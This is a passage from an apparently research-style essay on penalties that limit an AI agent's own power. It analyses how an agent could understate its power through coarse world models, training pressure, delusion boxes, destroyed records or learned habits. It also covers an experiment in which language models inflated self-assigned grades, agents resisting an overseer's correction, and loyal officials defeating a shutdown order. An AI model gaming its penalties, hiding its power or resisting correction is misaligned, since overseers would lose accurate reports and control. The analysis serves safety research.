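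They compare this to reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with how its reward is produced. They think the incentive is stronger here because changing the model also helps the agent achieve goals in the world, presumably by removing a limit on how it pursues them. They offer no proof or experiment, and they say the literature on the question is lacking. One older proposal they review would describe the world by billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and penalize an agent for shifting them. In a footnote, they assume the agent does not cheat by tampering with its own model.

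Naiff and Goel also describe a problem that can arise even when the agent has no incentive to understate its power. A concept that makes sense in one model can stop tracking what people care about when the model changes. Their example is a person who loses religious faith and no longer thinks private blasphemy has large consequences. A measure of power could fail in the same way. Suppose a model first represents officials as people who grant or refuse requests, and later represents the whole ministry as queues and processing times. A formula that counts the people who comply might then return zero.

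Heitzig and Potham, who want AI systems to increase human power, similarly warned in 2025 that faults in training a world model could lead to "convenient" but inaccurate models and so to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behavior. Their description of each person includes how often the person acts from habit, what those habits are, how reliably they pick the best action when deliberating, and what they expect others to do. Any of these could affect whether someone complies with a request. For example, a model that underestimates how often people obey an agent out of habit would understate that agent's power.

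Their system would gain by overestimating human power, while an agent penalized for its own power would gain by underestimating its own. A single mistake could do both. Suppose an official signs whatever the agent sends, but the model describes him as weighing every request on its merits. The model then overestimates the official's power and underestimates the agent's.

In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham repeated the warning and added that convenient errors could also come from choosing how detailed the model is and which goals to count when measuring power. They also pointed out that a model used for decisions must sometimes predict events that depend on its own predictions. An estimate of compliance could be one such prediction, because it affects the agent's penalty, the penalty affects what the agent asks for, and those requests may affect how willing officials are to comply later. The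 paper suggests that asking the model counterfactual questions might help, but it does not cover how to train world models. Like the 2025 paper, it names these faults as possibilities and does not test for them.

### Merging outcomes

Coarsening means merging states that a finer model would keep apart. Suppose a loyal official will approve an application, reject it, postpone it or refer it to a committee, whichever the agent asks. Each request reliably produces a different result, so the agent has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment.

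Suppose the model distinguishes only between decided and open applications. Approval and rejection become one state, postponement and referral become another, and the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. If the model records only "request handled", all four requests lead to the same state and the agent's empowerment is 0 bits. A penalty of λ per bit of empowerment falls from 2λ to λ and then to zero, although the official is as obedient as before.

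The general rule is the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let A be the agent's action, S′ the resulting state in the finer model and T the coarser state, which is a function of S′. Then, however the agent chooses its actions,

I(A; T) ≤ I(A; S′)

To prove it, note first that anyone who knows S′ also knows T, so S′ alone carries as much information about the action as the two together. The chain rule for information then gives

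I(A; S′) = I(A; S′, T) = I(A; T) + I(A; S′ | T)

The last term is the information S′ still provides about the action once T is known. It cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. The inequality holds for every distribution over actions, so it also holds for the maximum over those distributions, which is empowerment. Merging outcomes can therefore lower an agent's empowerment but never raise it.

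Merging states leaves the agent's measured power unchanged if the states differ only in ways that reveal nothing about the agent's choice. If the official signs approvals in blue or black ink at random, for example, a model can ignore the color without understating the agent's power.

A model can also merge the situations an agent might be in. If it does not distinguish the case where A is the loyal official from the case where B is, the office agent's empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.32. Merging lowers empowerment on average, but not in every case. Suppose official C either always or never carries out a yes-or-no request, with equal probability. A model that distinguishes the two cases gives the agent 1 bit if C is loyal and 0 if not, an average of 0.5. A model that merges them gives 0.32 either way, which understates the agent's power over a loyal C and overstates its power over a disloyal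 one.

### Measures that coarsening can raise

The data-processing inequality applies to empowerment because empowerment is a quantity of information. Coarsening can raise other measures of power.

Attainable utility depends on the value the coarser model gives a merged state. Suppose a goal is worth 1 if the official approves the application and 0 otherwise. With a loyal official, the agent's true attainable utility is 1. If the model merges approval with rejection and gives the merged state their average value, the calculated attainable utility falls to 1/2. If the model represents only "request handled", it falls to 1/4. But if the official will reject the application whatever the agent asks, the true attainable utility is 0, while the model that merges approval with rejection still gives 1/2.

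The measure that Heitzig and Potham propose for human power, the logarithm of a sum of squared probabilities, can also rise when a model merges outcomes. If a person can attain any one of k goals with certainty, the measure is log₂ k bits, the same as empowerment. But suppose four outcomes each occur with probability 1/4 whatever the person does. The measure is then log₂(4 × 1/16) = −2 bits. If a model merges all four into one certain outcome, the measure rises to 0, while empowerment is 0 both before and after the merger.

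In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham consider counting each state in the model as a possible goal instead of using a separate list of goals. Errors or manipulation could distort a separate list, for instance by dividing some goals into many more variants than others. Removing the list leaves one less thing to manipulate, but it makes measured power depend directly on how finely the model divides the world. In their 2025 paper, they avoided using single states as goals, partly because the resulting set would cause problems when someone refined the model.

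### Penalties on differences

The data-processing inequality concerns levels of power. It does not determine how coarsening changes a penalty on the difference in power between acting and doing nothing, because coarsening can affect the two levels unequally.

Suppose the agent can already get four distinct results from one official, and an action would replace him with another official who also offers four. The agent has 2 bits of empowerment whether or not it acts, so a penalty on the change in empowerment is zero. If the model merges the first official's results in pairs but keeps the second official's apart, the agent appears to go from 1 bit to 2, and the coarser model adds a penalty of λ for an action that gives the agent no extra power.

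A blurred model, which merges distinct outcomes, can also reduce such a penalty, but only if it blurs by the right amount. Suppose an action would raise the agent's empowerment from 2 bits to 3. If the model merges enough outcomes after the action to bring the 3 down to 2, the penalty disappears. If it merges more and brings the 3 down to 1, the absolute difference is 1 bit again, so a penalty on that difference is as large as it would be without blurring.

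When the penalty depends on the difference between the agent's power after acting and its power when idle, the agent can also gain from a model that overstates its idle power. The 2019 version of AUP is especially sensitive to this error because it also divides the difference by the idle value. If the attainable utility of a goal is 8 after acting and 5 when idle, the penalty before weighting is 3/5, or 0.6. If the model overstates the idle value as 7, the numerator shrinks and the denominator grows, so the penalty falls to 1/7, or about 0.14.

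### Why models leave distinctions out anyway

Every usable model treats some different states as the same. Naiff and Goel explain that any action rearranges huge numbers of atoms, so an impact measure that included every physical difference would be large for every action. Tracking only large objects does not solve this. In an example they borrow, an AI learns that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would displace so little mass by comparison that it would count as a trivial impact. The states a model should distinguish therefore depend on what people care about.

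An omission that lowers the penalty can be hard to recognize. If a model treats all officials alike, the penalty may have favored that simplification, or there may have been no reason to distinguish them.

An ordinary preference for simple models can produce the same result. Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, describes an agent that chooses as its world model the program q with the largest value of

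P(h | q) · 4^(−|q|)

where h is the history of the agent's actions and observations, P(h | q) is the probability that the program would produce those observations in response to those actions, and |q| is the program's length in bits. Each additional bit of program is worth having only if it makes the history at least four times as probable.

Suppose official A complies with 90% of the agent's requests and official B with 10%. A short program predicts 50% compliance from both. A program that tells them apart is 10 bits longer, so the agent adopts it only if it makes the history 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as probable as the short program does. Each request raises the longer program's relative probability by a factor of about 1.45 on average, so the agent is expected to need about 38 requests before it adopts that program. Until then, its model treats the two officials alike, even if power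 isn't penalized. If a penalty does discourage the agent from making requests, it may never collect that much evidence.

What a model represents also depends on what it is trained to predict. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that when an agent learns by predicting its future observations, its internal state needs to represent progress on a task only if some possible future observation could reveal it. The same would apply to loyalty. If nothing the agent might later observe depends on whether an official would disobey his superior for the agent, the model can learn to predict those observations without representing that loyalty.

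### How training can lower a prediction

A penalty on an agent's own power can discourage the agent from collecting evidence. If designers train the world model and the rest of the agent together, the penalty can also change what the model predicts from the evidence it has.

Here is an invented example. Let c be the model's prediction of how often an official complies with the agent's requests. The true rate is 0.9. The model observes whether the official complied in a fraction f of training steps, and the own-power penalty is 0.1 times c. Designers train the system to minimize the loss

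L(c) = f · (c − 0.9)² + 0.1 · c

The first term penalizes prediction errors. The second is the own-power penalty. To find the minimum, set the derivative to zero:

2f · (c − 0.9) + 0.1 = 0, so c = 0.9 − 0.05/f

Without the penalty, the best prediction would be 0.9 for any f above zero. With it, the best prediction is always too low, and the error grows as observations become rarer:

| Fraction of steps with an observation (f) | Prediction that minimizes the loss (c) | Loss at that prediction |
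|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.0875 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.085 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.065 |
| 1/18 | 0 | 0.045 |

For any f below 1/18, the formula gives a negative number. A probability cannot be negative, so the prediction stays at 0. The model then predicts that an official who complies nine times out of ten never complies.

In this example, training can produce the error without anyone intending it. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, repeatedly makes small adjustments that reduce the loss. Near c = 0.9, a slightly lower prediction adds almost nothing to the squared error but reduces the penalty at a constant rate, so training moves the prediction down. This continues until a further reduction would increase the squared error as much as it reduces the penalty.

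The error is largest where the model has the fewest observations, and some of the most important kinds of loyalty are rarely tested. An official may approve routine requests every day, which gives the model plenty of evidence about them. But he may go years without having to choose between the agent's instructions and a direct order from his minister, so the model has little evidence about which he would follow.

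The loss in the last column of the table falls as observations become rarer, from 0.085 at f = 0.5 to 0.065 at f = 0.1. If the agent's behavior influences f, training on this loss also favors behavior that keeps the official's compliance from being observed.

The size of the error depends on how designers measure accuracy. Many systems that predict probabilities use a logarithmic loss, which becomes infinite if the model assigns a probability of zero to something that happens. With a logarithmic loss instead of the squared error, the best prediction in this example is about 0.68 at f = 0.1 and 0.45 at f = 1/18. The model still understates compliance, but never predicts that it is impossible.

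The agent's task can also discourage the error. If the agent often needs to know whether the official will comply, a false prediction leads to bad plans and lowers its task reward, which has the same effect as giving the accuracy term more weight. But the task offers little protection when the official is useful for many possible goals but not for the agent's present task, which is the kind of power that a penalty on general ability is supposed to capture.

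### Stopping the penalty from changing the model

The example assumes that training passes the penalty's gradient back into the world model. Designers can block that gradient. The system still uses c to compute the penalty, but training adjusts c only to reduce the prediction error. The best prediction is then 0.9 again for any f above zero. Turner and colleagues went further in SafeLife by freezing the network that estimated attainable utility.

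Even with the gradient blocked, the agent can still influence f, because the penalty affects which actions it learns to take, and those actions determine what the model observes. Suppose the model starts with a prediction of 0.2 and each observation moves it, on average, a tenth of the remaining distance toward 0.9. The prediction averages about 0.81 after 20 requests, but only about 0.49 after 5. An agent that learns to make fewer requests will therefore have a lower penalty for longer, even though nothing distorts how the model learns from each request. If the agent makes no requests, f is zero and the prediction stays at 0.2.

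The agent can also influence which requests the model learns from. Suppose the official complies with 90% of important requests and 30% of trivial ones, but the model makes a single prediction for both. If three quarters of the agent's requests are trivial, the prediction will settle at 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45. This is accurate on average for the agent's requests, but it is half the true rate for important ones. If the model distinguished important requests from trivial ones, the agent could not lower the estimate in this way.

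Heitzig and Potham show this kind of feedback in a diagram of their own system. The AI system acts on an environment with people in it, and its observations feed back into its models of the world and of human behavior. Training the penalty model separately would keep the penalty from directly influencing its predictions, but its evidence would still have the same gaps if it learned only from the agent's interactions.

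### The delusion box

So far, the agent has not had to understand how its penalty works. An agent that did understand it might deliberately tamper with the evidence. The standard thought experiment is the delusion box, a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau introduced it in 2011. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, reports their finding that reinforcement learning agents would choose to use the box because it raises the reward they observe. He compares this to a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centers of their own brains.

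Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small gridworld. An agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area, and it sees only four squares at a time. It can add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens, by visiting a certain square. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

The office agent could do the reverse. Suppose its penalty depends on how many confirmations it sees from officials who have done what it asked. If it installs a filter that deletes those messages before it sees them, the count falls to zero while the officials keep complying.

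Hibbard's solution is to define an agent's utility by what its model infers about the world instead of by what it observes. He calls this a model-based utility function. In simplified notation,

u(h) = Σ over z of P(z | h, q) · u₀(h, z)

Here h is a possible history of actions and observations, q is the agent's current world model, and z is a history of the model's internal states that could have produced h. The function u₀ assigns a utility to each such possibility, and u is the average of these utilities, weighted by probability.

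The history h includes the agent's actions, among them the installation of the filter. An accurate model will therefore attribute the missing confirmations to the filter, not to the officials having stopped complying. If u₀ subtracts a penalty for each loyal official, the filter does not lower the expected penalty.

Hibbard adds that such an agent can increase its utility by estimating the state of the world more accurately, which requires it to keep observing. This gives it a positive reason to stay out of the delusion box. But he notes that in a world without randomness, an agent that has learned a perfect model can predict everything and gains nothing from further observation. His evidence that model-based agents avoid deluding themselves consists of examples, not a general theorem.

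An own-power penalty also weakens this argument because more accurate estimates can also raise the penalty if it measures attainable utility or general empowerment. A penalty on average empowerment fits Hibbard's formula better because it is linear in the probabilities, so the agent cannot expect to lower it by blinding itself.

All of this requires a model that can represent the power in question. If no internal state z records whether an official is loyal, u₀ cannot penalize the agent for that official's loyalty. Hibbard acknowledges that his approach needs an accurate model, but argues that agents with inaccurate ones will fail in much simpler ways, just as he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer. This is reassuring about errors that harm the agent, but an agent won't suffer a comparable accident if it underestimates the loyalty of officials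 it doesn't need to ask for anything.

### Would a planning agent change its own model?

Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's idea into what they call belief-based rewards, in which the reward function takes the agent's belief state as input instead of raw observations. A belief state is the agent's internal summary of everything it has seen and done that is relevant to its predictions.

A belief state means nothing without the model that produced it. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that an official is loyal. Its model might represent that belief as (0.9, 0.1), with the probability of loyalty first, or as (0.1, 0.9), with it second. If the own-power penalty is λ times the first number, changing from the first representation to the second lowers the penalty from 0.9λ to 0.1λ, although neither the official nor the agent's confidence in his loyalty has changed.

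Whether an agent has a reason to make such a change depends on which model it uses to evaluate the future. Suppose an agent expects a penalty of 0.09 in each of the next ten steps, or 0.9 in total. By giving up 0.2 in task reward, it can alter its model so that the predicted compliance falls to zero, which also reduces the penalty to zero. If the agent maximizes the reward it will actually receive, it counts the penalties as the altered model will compute them, and the change brings a net gain of 0.7. If it evaluates future events with its present model, it still predicts the same compliance from the officials, so the total penalty remains 0.9 and the change results in a net loss of 0.2.

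Everitt and colleagues define belief-based agents as agents that evaluate the future with their present model. In their paper, one version of this agent takes into account that a different model may guide its later actions, while the other plans as though its present model always will.

The agent that plans for changes to its model may try to preserve that model as an instrumental goal, that is, because doing so leads to reward. It has a reason to do this because a different model could lead to actions that look worse under the present one. This protects an accurate model from corruption, but it would also protect a bad one. Suppose training has left the predicted compliance at 0.4, and the overseer (the person or group that sets the penalty) wants to correct it to 0.9. After the correction, the agent would give up useful requests to avoid a penalty that is exaggerated according to its present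 model, so it would have a reason to resist the correction.

The agent that ignores future changes has no instrumental goal to influence its model, so it would not try to lower its own estimate of its power or stop the overseer from raising that estimate. This seems the safer design for a penalized agent, although the agent also has no reason to protect a good model from accidental damage.

These results qualify the claim by Naiff and Goel. An agent has an incentive to corrupt its own model if it counts future penalties as the corrupted model will compute them, but neither kind of belief-based agent does this. Everitt and colleagues derive their results from causal diagrams, assuming that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. A missing path in such a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal, but the presence of a path shows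 only that the goal is possible. Everitt and colleagues leave it to future work to turn the designs into practical algorithms and test them.

The analysis also concerns what an agent has reason to do, so it does not rule out changes that training makes. In the compliance example, gradient descent lowers c without any action by the agent. This could happen even if the agent had no instrumental goal concerning its model.

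Another limit is that the reward function has to interpret the belief state correctly, or the agent can enter belief states that the function misinterprets. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a reward function could encourage an agent to reveal its progress by rewarding it only when the task is clearly complete. A penalty that applies only when the agent's power is clear would instead encourage the agent to leave its power unclear.

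### An experiment with self-assigned grades

No published experiment appears to test whether penalizing an agent for its own power distorts its world model. The nearest is probably in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026), where language models could influence the measurement that determined their reward.

They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. They scored each summary by how closely it matched a reference text. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

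In the control condition, the reward was the true score. In a second condition, which Africa and Ting call "Honest", the model also graded its own answer between 0 and 1, but the reward was still the true score. In the "Selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was its reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from using the grade as the reward rather than from self-grading itself.

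The effect was clearest in summarization. With Llama in the Selfgrade condition, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it was not, so only the difference, about 0.37, can be attributed to the incentive. The models overrated themselves much less where the right answer was obvious. In the Honest condition, inflation on arithmetic and film reviews was close to zero or negative, compared with about 0.20 on film reviews in the Selfgrade condition.

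Africa and Ting suggest that manipulation is more attractive when a task is ambiguous, because a model is then less likely to earn a high reward honestly. If so, estimates of loyalty could be vulnerable too, since the question of how far a person would go for the agent rarely has an obvious right answer. But three tasks are too few to establish that ambiguity caused the difference.

The researchers used REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a model's outputs more likely when they lead to above-average reward. It passes no gradient through the reward itself. The grades rose anyway, because the model generated them as part of its output and training favored outputs with higher reward. Blocking a penalty's gradient would therefore not be enough to prevent understatement if the agent states its own power as an output and training reinforces low estimates.

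Africa and Ting also prove that an agent that maximizes reward will always manipulate if an action that gives the maximum reward of 1 is always available and no honest action can earn more than some amount r below 1. Manipulating instead of acting honestly for one step gains the agent at least 1 − r. In the Selfgrade condition, a grade of 1 was always available and accuracy earned nothing.

By contrast, an agent with an own-power penalty would still earn an ordinary reward for its task, so it could do the task well while understating its power. Mistral's results in arithmetic are closer to this case, since it kept an accuracy of about 0.75 while inflating its grades. An overseer who judged the penalized agent only by its work might not notice that it was understating its power.

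The experiment is limited as evidence about world models. The researchers did not examine whether the models' internal estimates of their own accuracy changed along with the grades they wrote. Llama may have come to represent its summaries as excellent, or it may only have learned to write a high number. The models also did not have to predict how people would behave, and their reward did not depend on power. Africa and Ting caution that they tested only two small models, and that writing a higher grade is a very simple form of manipulation. Larger models might resist such manipulation or find subtler forms of it.

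## Does an agent that cannot see its power lose the use of it?

An agent whose world model understates its power receives too small a penalty. But if the agent also plans with that model, it cannot make use of the power the model leaves out. For example, it cannot build a plan around a loyal official if it does not know that he is loyal. This is the best reply to the worry about own-power penalties. If this held in general, an understated penalty would do little harm.

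### One model for planning and penalty

The argument applies most directly to agents designed to plan. The online essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes such a design, in which the agent learns to predict what will happen and how much reward it will receive, then takes the actions it predicts will bring the most reward. It can aim only for things defined by concepts its world model already contains. If the model has no concept of an official who would disobey his minister for the agent, the official's willingness to disobey cannot be the agent's reason for choosing a plan.

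Suppose the penalty is λ · V_M, where V_M is the highest chance of success that the model M predicts for any plan. Let V be the actual chance of success of the plan with that highest prediction. If the model's predictions about the plans the agent would choose are right on average, V equals V_M, and the agent can achieve no more than it is penalized for.

A model can be right on average without being detailed. If it treats officials A and B as interchangeable and predicts 50% compliance from each, an agent that picks one at random will succeed half the time, as predicted. So the argument can still hold when the model is coarse, but it fails when the model's prediction is too low. The argument also assumes that the agent chooses all its actions by planning with this model, and that designers measure power with respect to the goals the agent actually pursues.

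### Turner's bound

Turner developed a version of the reply for attainable utility preservation (AUP), whose auxiliary goals can differ from the agent's task. He saw a loophole in this. Suppose the auxiliary goal is survival, with a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays switched on. The agent could build a machine that watches its behavior and, whenever the agent pursues survival, limits its prospects of survival to what they originally were. The agent could then become far more capable at its task while its attainable utility for survival stayed the same.

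Turner's remedy is to use the task reward R itself as the auxiliary goal. Let V_R(s) be the most task reward the agent could attain from state s, and let V_P(s) be the most it could attain after subtracting the penalty. Then

V_P(s) ≤ V_R(s)

The penalty is never negative, so no plan earns more penalized reward than task reward. The agent's penalized reward therefore cannot exceed V_R, the most task reward any plan can earn. An agent that manipulated the penalty calculation by actually lowering V_R would also lower this limit on its own objective.

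The bound only prevents V_P from exceeding V_R. If V_R is 10 and V_P is 6, the agent can still raise V_P by up to 4 without changing V_R. Turner noticed this and doubted that it mattered much.

His assumption that the agent observes its whole environment and can instantly compute the best plan matters more here. An office agent can do neither, so it has only its model's estimates of V_R and V_P. The bound still holds between the two estimates, but the reward the agent actually collects can exceed both. The bound also concerns only the current task. A loyal official who is useless for that task does not raise V_R, so his loyalty adds nothing to the penalty. This omission may not matter until someone gives the agent a different task.

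### Shared observations

Everitt and colleagues consider agents that might fake the input to their own reward function. If the agent and the reward function share the same observations, an agent that fakes them may lose information it needs. This curtails the incentive to fake them "somewhat", as Everitt and colleagues put it, but not if the agent and the reward function have separate observations.

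They credit the point to Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, whose analysis of the delusion box also indicates how weak the restraint can be. One of the paper's agents observes a reward signal and other information about the world. It can program the box to replace the reward with the maximum of 1 and leave the other information unchanged, so it keeps learning about the world while it cheats. Ring and Orseau calculate that it will do this, at the latest, once it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to the box's existence, where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, the threshold is 2/3.

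Two of the other agents have to overwrite the rest of what they see to use the box. One pursues a goal defined by its observations, and the other tries to predict them. Both blind themselves this way because nothing else they care about depends on seeing. Only the agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to avoid using the box constantly.

When Ring and Orseau let the environment alter the agent's code, so that the agent can in effect die, real information helps it survive. They think the goal-seeking agent might still find or create a safe place, for example by hiding or negotiating, and use the delusion box there.

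How well this restrains the office agent therefore depends on how selectively it can blind itself. If it can only block all its messages, it loses the ones it needs for its work, but if it can delete just the confirmations from officials it never needs, it lowers its measured power and loses nothing. Sharing observations protects only the agent's knowledge of the people its task depends on, and a penalty on general power should cover other people too.

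### When the agent has to aim its request

The reply is strongest in the original case of officials A and B, where the agent can make only one request and doesn't know which official is loyal. The agent's attainable utility for a signature is 0.5, and no plan available to it does better. A penalty of λ/2 therefore correctly measures what the agent can do, even though one of the two requests it could make is certain to work.

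Logicians who study strategic ability draw the same distinction. *Intelligence in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yuan, 2019) gives an example based on the Battle of the Atlantic. An Allied convoy can take any of three routes. Mines block one of them, and neither the British nor the Germans know which. British intelligence then learns which route a German U-boat will take. At least one of the other two routes is free of mines, so the British have a strategy that would save the convoy. They know that they have one, but not which one it is.

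In their logic, a group has the power to bring about an outcome only if one course of action works in every situation that the group cannot tell apart. The British fail this test on their own but pass it together with the Russians, who know where the mines are. The office agent also fails, because asking A works in only one of the two situations it cannot tell apart, and asking B works only in the other.

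Other authors use different names for this distinction. In *Doing Without Action Types* (2021), Duijf, Broersen and colleagues write that someone has the causal ability to bring about a result, but lacks the epistemic one, if she could perform an action that guarantees it but doesn't know which action that is. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) distinguishes *de dicto* knowledge, knowing that some strategy works, from *de re* knowledge, knowing of a particular strategy that it works. Only the second ensures that an agent can carry the strategy out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a person who rolls a six with a fair die. In one sense she was able to, since she did, but she had no control over it. An office agent that guesses right has this weaker kind of ability.

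Attainable utility adds degrees to these distinctions. If the U-boat takes route 2 and each route is equally likely to hold the mines, the British can send the convoy along route 1 or route 3 and save it with probability 2/3. They fail the logicians' test but still have considerable power. An overseer worried about what an agent might do would care about a 2/3 chance of success as well as about what the agent can guarantee.

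### When the agent could find out

Suppose the agent can learn who is loyal in one step, and a signature one step later is worth 0.9 times as much as a signature now. The agent can guess immediately, which is worth 0.5, or find out and then ask, which is worth 0.9. Its attainable utility is therefore 0.9 before it learns who is loyal and 1 afterward. Under a penalty on the level of power, staying ignorant reduces the penalty by only 0.1λ per step, because the penalty already includes most of the power the agent could gain by looking.

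The agent reduces its penalty far more by making discovery impossible. If it deletes the records that would show who is loyal, its attainable utility falls to 0.5, and its penalty is 0.5λ lower per step than if it knew. A long enough delay has the same effect. If finding out takes k steps, finding out and then asking is worth 0.9ᵏ, which is about 0.53 for six steps and 0.48 for seven. Requiring seven steps of paperwork to see the records would reduce the penalty as much as destroying them, because the agent's best plan would then be to guess, which is worth 0.5.

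The online essay *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes the general problem that an agent can reduce an impact penalty by restricting its own future actions, because the penalty depends on what the agent could do later. In the essay's gridworld, an agent earns its reward by reaching a blue button, and designers penalize it for becoming better able to press a red one. The shortest path to the blue button passes close to the red one. If the agent can first make itself unable to turn while walking, it can take that path without becoming better able to press the red button.

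Such restrictions do not fully defeat the reply, because the agent does give something up. Without the records, it can get a signature only half the time. But it can choose restrictions that don't interfere with its own task, and other people may need what it destroys. An overseer who wanted to know which officials were loyal to the agent couldn't use the records either. The restriction may also be temporary, since anyone who remembers which officials were loyal can tell the agent.

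Penalties on changes in power have a different effect. AUP in its original form would penalize the agent for deleting the records, since that lowers what it can achieve. Turner's later version penalizes only increases:

penalty = λ · max(V_R after acting − V_R after idling, 0) / D

Here D is how much worse it is to idle for one step than to follow the best plan. Turner chose this divisor so that the penalty would not become negligible when the absolute changes are small. Deleting the records adds no penalty under this rule, but it doesn't reduce the penalty either, because the rule doesn't keep penalizing the agent for power it already has.

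In this example, Turner's version removes the agent's motive to destroy information but leaves a strong motive to ignore it. If V_R again depends on the agent's beliefs, looking raises it from 0.9 to 1. The best plan is worth 0.9 and idling for one step is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so D is 0.09. Dividing the 0.1 rise in V_R by D gives a penalty for looking of about 1.11λ. Guessing is worth 0.5 with no penalty, and looking first is worth 0.9 − 1.11λ, so the agent guesses whenever λ is above 0.36.

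### When the model is wrong about people

So far, the model has been right on average. Now suppose that the agent has time to ask both officials. Exactly one of them is loyal, so asking both always gets the signature, and the true attainable utility is 1. A crude model gives each official an independent 10% chance of complying. According to that model, the chance that at least one will comply is

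1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

The penalty is 0.19λ when it should be λ. Whether the agent can still use the power depends on how much a request subtracts from its reward. Suppose a signature is worth 2 and each request subtracts 0.1. The model predicts a gain of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 from a request, so the agent asks one official and, if he refuses, asks the other. It gets its signature every time. Turner's bound holds throughout. Before deductions for requests, the model estimates V_R at 0.38 and V_P lower still, but the agent actually receives 2.

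If the agent lost 0.3 with each request, it would not ask, and so it would not use the power missing from its penalty. The reply therefore works when the agent loses a lot by using its power and fails when it loses little. This is unfortunate, because an AI agent loses very little by sending one more message.

Experience may correct the error. Each signature is evidence against a model that predicted refusals, so an agent that asks often should soon have a better estimate, unless the penalty keeps the prediction low during training. The correction comes too late for loyalty that matters only once. In a June 2020 talk, which he published under the name TurnTrout, Turner was asked whether an agent confined to a box already has the power it would gain by leaving if it can think of a way out. He answered that an agent with consistent beliefs does not expect to gain power on average. But an agent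 that thinks escape is too hard will see itself as much more powerful only when someone unexpectedly lets it out. A penalty based on the agent's beliefs would also rise only then.

Loyal people can also help without being asked. *Power and Luck* (2012) quotes definitions by the political theorist Brian Barry that separate this benefit from the benefit of asking. For Barry, luck is how likely people are to get what they want without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying improves their chances. He ties power to the ability to change outcomes, so he would not call the benefit of unrequested help power.

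Suppose an overseer orders a shutdown, and official C, who controls the switch, would ignore the order with probability 0.6 if the agent said nothing and 0.7 if it asked him to. The agent's luck is 0.6 and its decisiveness is 0.1. If its model leaves out C's loyalty, the agent may never think of asking, which removes the 0.1. The order still fails 60% of the time, just as the pistol that Hibbard mistakes for a hair dryer fires whatever he believes about it. That failure is the same problem for the overseer whether its cause counts as power or as luck. The shared-model argument applies only to what an agent can plan, not to what other people do for it unprompted.

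Some penalties don't count help that the agent gets without giving orders, even if its model is accurate. In the gridworld with two buttons, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* lets the agent build a second robot and send it past the red button. If the robot obeys orders, the agent's measured power goes up, because the agent could tell it to press the button. But a robot that takes no orders can stand beside the button without raising the agent's penalty, as long as it never presses it. Similarly, an agent penalized for how many people obey it would do better with supporters who share its aims but ignore its instructions.

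### When the agent acts from habit

The reply also assumes that the agent acts on plans made in its world model. Many trained systems have no separate planner. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* notes that foresighted planning might or might not arise in model-free reinforcement learning, which trains behavior without a built-in model for planning. Such a system can learn which actions work without representing why they work. Everitt and colleagues likewise do not assume that an agent needs advanced causal reasoning to exploit its reward process, and they cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett for the idea that competence often comes before comprehension.

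Here is how that could happen in the office. The agent at first asks A or B at random. Whenever it gets a signature, training moves the probability of making the same choice again a tenth of the way toward 1. Refusals change nothing. If A is the loyal official, only requests to A ever succeed, and after n signatures the probability of asking A is

1 − 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ

After 22 signatures, the agent succeeds about 95% of the time. If the penalty model still treats the officials as interchangeable and predicts 50% compliance from each, the penalty is λ/2. The difference comes from hidden knowledge, which is information the agent uses but the penalty model does not include.

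The penalty model may catch up without learning which official is loyal. If it keeps training on the outcomes of the agent's requests, its single estimate of compliance will drift toward 95%, because nearly all of those requests now go to A. The agent keeps its advantage in knowledge only if something stops these updates, and freezing the penalty model would be enough. Turner and colleagues froze theirs in SafeLife, though they did not test for such a gap in knowledge.

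An agent with a built-in planner could also develop habits. The essay on model-based agents describes a design in which the world model and the value function, which estimates future reward, can be separate. When an unexpected reward arrives, a simple update may raise the value of whatever the agent was considering. Writing to A could then acquire a high value while the world model still predicted an even chance of success. The agent would favor A, and a penalty computed from the world model alone would miss this preference. But a planner can compare its value estimates with its predictions and revise one to fit the other, so the mismatch might not last.

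Habits work in fewer situations than plans do. At a talk by Turner (TurnTrout), the AI researcher Daniel Filan pointed out that a trained Atari player does not obviously take a goal as an input. It has learned to play one game, and nobody can simply give it another objective. Turner agreed that this would be a real concern for anyone implementing his measure, which he offered mainly as a conceptual tool. The office agent's habit might likewise be useless for an unfamiliar kind of request. But a signature serves many purposes, so an agent that reliably gets documents signed has a fairly general ability, even if it cannot use that ability in its plans.

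### Power an agent has and power it knows how to use

Two quantities have been in play throughout these cases. Let u(a, s) be 1 if request a gets the signature in situation s and 0 otherwise, and let p(s) be the agent's probability for that situation. Then

power possessed = Σₛ p(s) · (max over a of u(a, s))

power known = max over a of (Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s))

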